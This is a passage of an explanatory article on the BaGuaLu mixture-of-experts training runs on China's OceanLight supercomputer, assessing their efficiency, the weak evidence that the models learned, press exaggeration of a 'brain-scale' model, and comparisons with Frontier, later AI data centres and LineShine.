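The first two models differ in size by a factor of 7.5 but run at similar speeds. The 174-trillion-parameter model runs at less than a quarter of the speed of the 14.5-trillion-parameter model because it has only one copy of each expert. ParO therefore cannot divide the updates between copies, and every node must update all of its own expert parameters.

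Each node updates about 20 million expert parameters per step in the smallest model, 150 million in the middle one and 1.8 billion in the largest. Updating a parameter takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic, which suits the SW26010-Pro poorly. The useful arithmetic per token also falls, because a token passes through three experts instead of ten or twelve. The optimiser step therefore dominates the running time.

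The 174-trillion-parameter configuration is thus an awkward fit for this machine. It has the most parameters because the team gave every node its own experts, but that meant abandoning the technique that made the other two models efficient.

### The case for it as systems research

Ma and colleagues presented BaGuaLu as a contribution to supercomputing. They argued that the growth of AI models was bringing AI and high-performance computing together, but that running AI on supercomputers still required designing the software around each machine's hardware. Judged as supercomputing, the results are strong. BaGuaLu sustained an exaflops on 37 million cores while training the 14.5-trillion-parameter model, even though the processor has little memory bandwidth for its speed. Training also used the network heavily, whereas the nodes in the prize-winning quantum simulation worked almost independently.

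The authors criticized that network. MoDa keeps the All-Reduce off the slower links, but tokens must still cross them in every layer.

In the Tsinghua group's 2026 sequel, Zhai and colleagues trained a 1.04-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs from an unnamed vendor. The GPUs' combined peak in a 16-bit format was about 5.9 exaflops, close to the 5.31 of the OceanLight nodes. Training sustained 2.012 exaflops, or 35% of peak by the group's own calculation, which is about twice the speed of BaGuaLu's 14.5-trillion-parameter model. Better hardware and four more years of work on MoE software must both have contributed, but the two papers don't give enough information to separate their effects. Although the machines had similar peak speeds, the group chose a model with far fewer parameters than BaGuaLu's, and it used about 35 billion of them per token.

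### What did any of the models learn?

The paper's only evidence of learning comes from the 1.93-trillion-parameter model. The team trained it for 500 iterations on half the machine, and its loss fell to 3.46.

This loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. A model guessing at random from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would score about 10. A loss of 3.46 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3%, so the model had clearly learned something. The result is also a good check on the software, because the loss would probably not have fallen so far if the FP16 arithmetic or the communication had badly corrupted the gradients.

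Ma and colleagues described the model as near convergence, the point where further training brings little improvement. They cited the M6 paper by Lin and colleagues in support, but its results suggest otherwise. Lin and colleagues reported a loss of 2.297 for their 100-billion-parameter MoE model and 2.253 for an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model, though the smaller model had already been trained on plain text. A loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 10%. Even the small models in the paper by Yang and colleagues reached losses below 2.7.

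These comparisons are imperfect. The mix of training tasks affects the loss, and an iteration on 48,000 nodes may process far more tokens than one on a GPU cluster, so 500 iterations could be more training than it seems. Still, it's hard to call a model with nearly two trillion parameters almost fully trained when much smaller models had reached a considerably lower loss on the same data.

There is no loss curve for either of the larger models, and no downstream test, such as answering questions or captioning images, for a model of any size. A separate Alibaba project provided more substantial evidence at the time. In *M6-10T*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a 10-trillion-parameter MoE model on 512 Nvidia V100 GPUs for about ten days and 15,000 steps, and published its loss curve alongside that of an earlier one-trillion-parameter model.

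That project also took a shortcut by sharing one set of parameters across all 48 layers in the first stage, which cut the time per step from around 180 seconds to 14. Those timings and the ten-day total imply that only about 4,000 steps used separate parameters for each layer, 10 trillion in all. The researchers left open whether the low loss would improve performance on practical tasks. Even so, the model went through much more training than any model in the BaGuaLu paper, on a small fraction of the hardware.

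### What training the largest model would have taken

OceanLight's speed was probably not the main obstacle to training the largest model properly. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so at 230 petaflops the machine could train the 174-trillion-parameter model on about 20 million tokens per second. At that rate, it could process all 111.8 billion tokens of M6-Corpus, the dataset used for the M6 models, in about an hour and a half.

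Each expert would learn too little from M6-Corpus. Dividing its 111.8 billion tokens among 96,000 experts gives each one an average of 1.2 million tokens to train 604 million parameters. Providing even one token per parameter would require about 58 trillion tokens, more than 500 times the size of M6-Corpus. Processing them would take about a month at the measured speed. This estimate assumes that the experts share the load equally and that each token goes to one expert per layer, but using two experts per token would only halve the data required.

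Even with more data, the model might not have been good, because a transformer with three layers has few successive steps for processing its input. More layers would have required more memory and computing time on every node. The measured 230 petaflops is good evidence that OceanLight could run training steps on 174 trillion parameters. A useful model of that size would have needed a long training run on a vastly larger dataset, followed by tests of what it could do, but Ma and colleagues reported neither.

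## What did the results say about China's AI computing power?

The general press picked up BaGuaLu in June 2022, two months after the conference presentation, and reported the "capability to train" a 174-trillion-parameter model as a model already trained. According to the South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model*, the team had trained it on a machine on a par with Frontier, the American supercomputer that had just topped the TOP500. Together, the two claims suggested that China had caught up with the United States in computing power for AI. But the team had published no evidence that it had trained such a model, and its machine was on a par with Frontier only in FP64 arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses.

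### How the story grew

The comparison with the brain came from Ma and colleagues, who wrote in their abstract that 174 trillion parameters rival the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in a human brain. The newspaper went further and called the model "as sophisticated as a human brain". It also listed possible uses such as self-driving vehicles and facial recognition, although the team had reported no tests on practical tasks. A team member confirmed to the newspaper that the presentation was genuine, but asked for anonymity because the issue was sensitive.

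Other outlets repeated the report and added mistakes of their own. Cuthbertson (2022), in the Independent's *China achieves ‘brain-scale’ AI with latest supercomputer*, was more careful in places, noting that the parameter count rivals the number of synapses only "by some estimates", but confused OceanLight with its predecessor, TaihuLight. Tom's Hardware, in *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer*, credited the research to NRCPC, which built the machine, instead of to Tsinghua and its partners.

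The two speed figures published for OceanLight measure different things. The quantum simulation sustained 4.4 exaflops on 107,520 nodes, while 5.3 exaflops is the theoretical FP16 peak of the 96,000 nodes that BaGuaLu used. Tom's Hardware was also suspicious of these figures because OceanLight's performance appeared to have risen from 4.4 exaflops to 5.3, and it concluded that the published numbers were "not really accurate". Caution was still justified because BaGuaLu never ran faster than 1.18 exaflops, so anyone who took 5.3 for a measured training speed would have overestimated it more than fourfold.

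Reading the paper carefully was enough to avoid most of this. The Decoder's *Artificial Intelligence* described BaGuaLu as a framework for training models and said researchers might soon use it for models beyond 100 trillion parameters. The outlet pointed out that no one would learn whether AI capabilities keep improving at that size until then.

The stronger version also entered the technical literature. *Dive into Big Model Training* (Liu and Jiang, July 2022) listed BaGuaLu in a table of "large-scale models released in recent years", with 174 trillion parameters against 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, although nobody had released such a model. The thousandfold difference in size is also misleading, because GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token, while BaGuaLu's largest model used about 2 billion. It therefore did roughly a ninetieth as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3.

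Forecasters also had to decide what counted as training. *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved as "Yes" on 28 March 2022. The date, about a week before the conference presentation, suggests that BaGuaLu was the reason. Forecasters gave a 15% chance of "Yes" on a related question that covers only dense models, which use every parameter for every input.

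### Was OceanLight on a par with Frontier?

On LINPACK, it probably was. Frontier's first score was 1.102 exaflops, and OceanLight's leaked score was 1.05.

Frontier was well ahead of OceanLight in 16-bit speed, which is the fairer comparison for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives 16-bit peaks of 14.4 exaflops for Frontier and 5.95 for OceanLight, a ratio of 2.4. Its OceanLight figure is higher than 5.3 exaflops because it covers about 108,000 processors. Comparing OceanLight's 5.3 exaflops with Frontier's 1.102 makes OceanLight look faster, but the first figure is a theoretical FP16 speed and the second is a measured FP64 speed.

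Cuthbertson also reported, correctly, that OceanLight had four times as many cores as Frontier. But the core counts are almost useless for comparing speed, because a Sunway core is small and simple and Frontier's GPUs do most of its arithmetic.

### Was the model as complex as a brain?

Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from about 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The BaGuaLu model's 174 trillion parameters exceed the lowest estimate and are about a sixth of the highest, so "rivals" is defensible if it only compares the number of parameters with the number of synapses.

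The comparison with the brain is much harder to defend as a statement about complexity. A synapse is a living connection whose behaviour depends on its chemistry and recent activity, whereas a parameter is one stored number. Nobody has established how many parameters it would take to reproduce what a synapse does. The parameter count also doesn't depend on whether the model has learned anything, so a 174-trillion-parameter network filled with random numbers would rival the brain equally well by this measure.

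### The case that the results mattered

The results showed that China had a machine with exascale speed in the number formats AI uses, and that its processors were designed in China. The Next Platform wrote in October 2021 that the quantum simulation was a good sign for AI because it relied heavily on mixed-precision arithmetic. BaGuaLu then sustained an exaflops in neural-network training.

OceanLight had a lot of computing power for its time. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, or six per parameter per token, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. At the one exaflops that BaGuaLu sustained on its 14.5-trillion-parameter model, this would take less than four days. That estimate is optimistic, because a dense model like GPT-3 needs work divided differently between nodes and might run more slowly. But even at a quarter of that speed, OceanLight could have trained a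 model of GPT-3's size in about two weeks.

Policy researchers seem to have written little about BaGuaLu itself. The most informative assessment of the hardware is a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers compiled by Pilz and colleagues at Georgetown University, the research group Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It lists OceanLight as the world's leading AI supercomputer in June 2021, ahead of Summit, the leader a year earlier. Frontier had overtaken OceanLight by June 2022, the month of the newspaper reports.

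OceanLight was a borderline case for the dataset, which is meant for machines with chips suited to AI. Its processors mainly serve as general-purpose CPUs. It was included because they support 16-bit arithmetic and the system ranked among the ten fastest of its time.

China's share of the computing power in the dataset rose to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to around 15% by March 2025. Pilz and colleagues didn't know whether the rise was real, because they estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. OceanLight was one of the largest systems in the dataset and probably contributed a good deal to the rise, so China's apparent strength in 2022 depends partly on whether OceanLight's processors count as AI chips.

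### The case for reading less into them

BaGuaLu was a demonstration on OceanLight, a shared machine that scientists also wanted for flame simulations, quantum physics and many other projects. A company developing language models needs computing power for months of experiments as well as for the final training run. The paper shows what the whole machine could do for a short time, but not how much of the machine's time would be allocated to AI.

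Software was another obstacle. Ma and colleagues tailored a training system to the Sunway hardware, which few other AI developers could easily have done. Chinese chips built specifically for AI have had similar problems. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

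The phrase "without US chips" describes the processor's design, but manufacturing the processor is a separate problem. Pilz and colleagues note that China's chip production has suffered badly because the country can't make or import crucial lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Building an exascale computer with Chinese processors was an impressive achievement, but it didn't show that China could produce competitive AI chips in large numbers.

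### How much computing power was it?

Nvidia's A100 was the leading AI chip when OceanLight began operating. It has a 16-bit peak of 312 teraflops, so the 5.31 exaflops of BaGuaLu's nodes equals about 17,000 A100s:

5.31 × 10^18 ÷ (312 × 10^12) ≈ 17,000

OceanLight's total memory bandwidth is surprisingly close to that of 17,000 A100s, given that bandwidth is its weakness in FP64 work. The original A100 delivers 1,555 gigabytes per second, or about 26 petabytes per second for 17,000 of them, while OceanLight's 96,000 nodes deliver about 29 petabytes per second. OceanLight's bigger disadvantage is that it needs between five and six processors to match each A100, so it has to divide a model into more pieces and send more data between them.

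BaGuaLu reached 22% of peak performance at best. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% for large training runs on other systems. At 40%, about 9,500 A100s would match BaGuaLu's fastest run, or somewhat more if they were training a mixture-of-experts model, which is harder to run efficiently. A single Chinese company, DeepSeek, had a cluster of about this size. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes the 10,000 A100s it used for deep learning.

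OceanLight is much smaller than the AI data centres of 2026. The table gives computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the A100's successor) that would together match a system's speed. The first four rows use figures from Pilz and colleagues, except for OceanLight's power, which comes from the 2021 leak. The last two rows use estimates by Epoch AI.

| System | Date | H100-equivalents | Power |
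|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, United States | June 2020 | 3,500 | 13 MW |
| OceanLight, China | June 2021 | 6,000 | 35 MW |
| Frontier, United States | June 2022 | 14,600 | 40 MW |
| Colossus, United States | March 2025 | 200,000 | 300 MW |
| Huawei Horinger, China | November 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| Colossus 2, United States | November 2026 | about 1.2 million | 946 MW |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 second in the world, behind an Anthropic and Amazon site with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

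Colossus 2 has about 27 times OceanLight's reported power of 35 megawatts, but the gap in computing is far larger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the Horinger site at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, or almost 200 times OceanLight. Newer chips do much more work per watt, so comparing power alone understates the gap. The estimates may not all define an H100-equivalent in the same way, and OceanLight's power figure is doubtful, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

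Horinger, a company-owned site in Inner Mongolia, is a better guide to China's current AI hardware than OceanLight. It uses Huawei's own Ascend AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and has about 13 times OceanLight's computing power.

### What researchers did with OceanLight next

Much of the later AI work on OceanLight used neural networks to speed up science. In April 2022, insideHPC's *Exascale in China?* reported on a deep-learning simulation of quantum systems with many interacting particles. The largest system had 1,296 spins, so a full description would need 2^1296 numbers, far too many for any computer to store. The program ran on up to 40 million cores, with an efficiency of 94% when the problem grew along with the number of cores and 72% when its size was fixed.

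The researchers didn't report a speed in flops, which left the results open to very different interpretations. Steve Conway of the market research firm Hyperion Research thought the work made it more credible that China had withheld LINPACK results to avoid further American restrictions. insideHPC also mentioned a rival theory, that China had withheld them because it was behind and wanted to avoid embarrassment, and said the simulation could support either.

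Guo and colleagues reported that their 2025 flame simulation sustained 1.19 exaflops in mixed precision, or 21.8% of peak, almost the same as BaGuaLu's best result. The simulation, intended for designing rocket engines, used two previously trained neural networks. One predicted the rates of chemical reactions, and the other predicted properties such as density and temperature under extreme pressure. The networks replaced much slower conventional calculations, which allowed a simulation with 618 billion cells. Part of the difficulty was that the Sunway processor has no special hardware for the exponential-like functions that many neural networks apply between layers.

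In another project, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's supercomputer breakthrough uses 37 million processor cores*, scientists combined an AI model with OceanLight to study the quantum chemistry of real molecules. These projects show that OceanLight remained useful for AI in a broad sense, but they provide little evidence about training language models, which requires long runs on huge amounts of text.

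The Tsinghua group led by Zhai Jidong used GPUs instead of OceanLight for the language model in BaGuaLu-2. The group's project page for the original BaGuaLu repeats the 2022 abstract and mentions no later models.

### LineShine

In June 2026, another Chinese supercomputer, LineShine, received an official TOP500 result, which OceanLight never had. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine sustained 2.198 exaflops on LINPACK, 80% of its peak. It was the first system on the list to pass two exaflops using only CPUs. Its 304-core processors are a custom Chinese design, and it draws 42.2 megawatts.

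LineShine's smallest improvement over OceanLight was in mixed-precision arithmetic, the kind closest to AI work. Its LINPACK score is about twice OceanLight's leaked one, and its 22 petaflops on the memory-bound HPCG benchmark is nearly four times OceanLight's best result under the standard rules. On the mixed-precision version of LINPACK, it reached 7.92 exaflops, only about 1.6 times what OceanLight reportedly managed in 2023. That put it fourth in the world, behind three American machines and at less than half the speed of the leader, El Capitan. LineShine looks like a computer for scientific simulation, whose designers fixed OceanLight's worst weakness, its slowness on memory-bound work, and gave less priority to low-precision speed.

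Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) similarly interpreted the result more as a sign of China's wish to show self-sufficiency than of its standing in AI. Addison Snell, head of the research firm Intersect360, was less surprised by LineShine's speed than by China's decision to submit it and seek recognition. LineShine has no advanced AI chips, probably because of export controls on the tools for making them, according to Reuters.

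Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation argued that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies submitted their systems. A rough calculation supports the general point that unsubmitted systems could outrank LineShine, even for FP64. TOP500 (2026) lists Microsoft's Eagle, which has 14,400 H100s, at 0.56 exaflops. By March 2025, the first Colossus had about 14 times as many chips of the same generation. If it ran LINPACK as efficiently as Eagle, it would score nearly 8 exaflops, more than three times LineShine's result.
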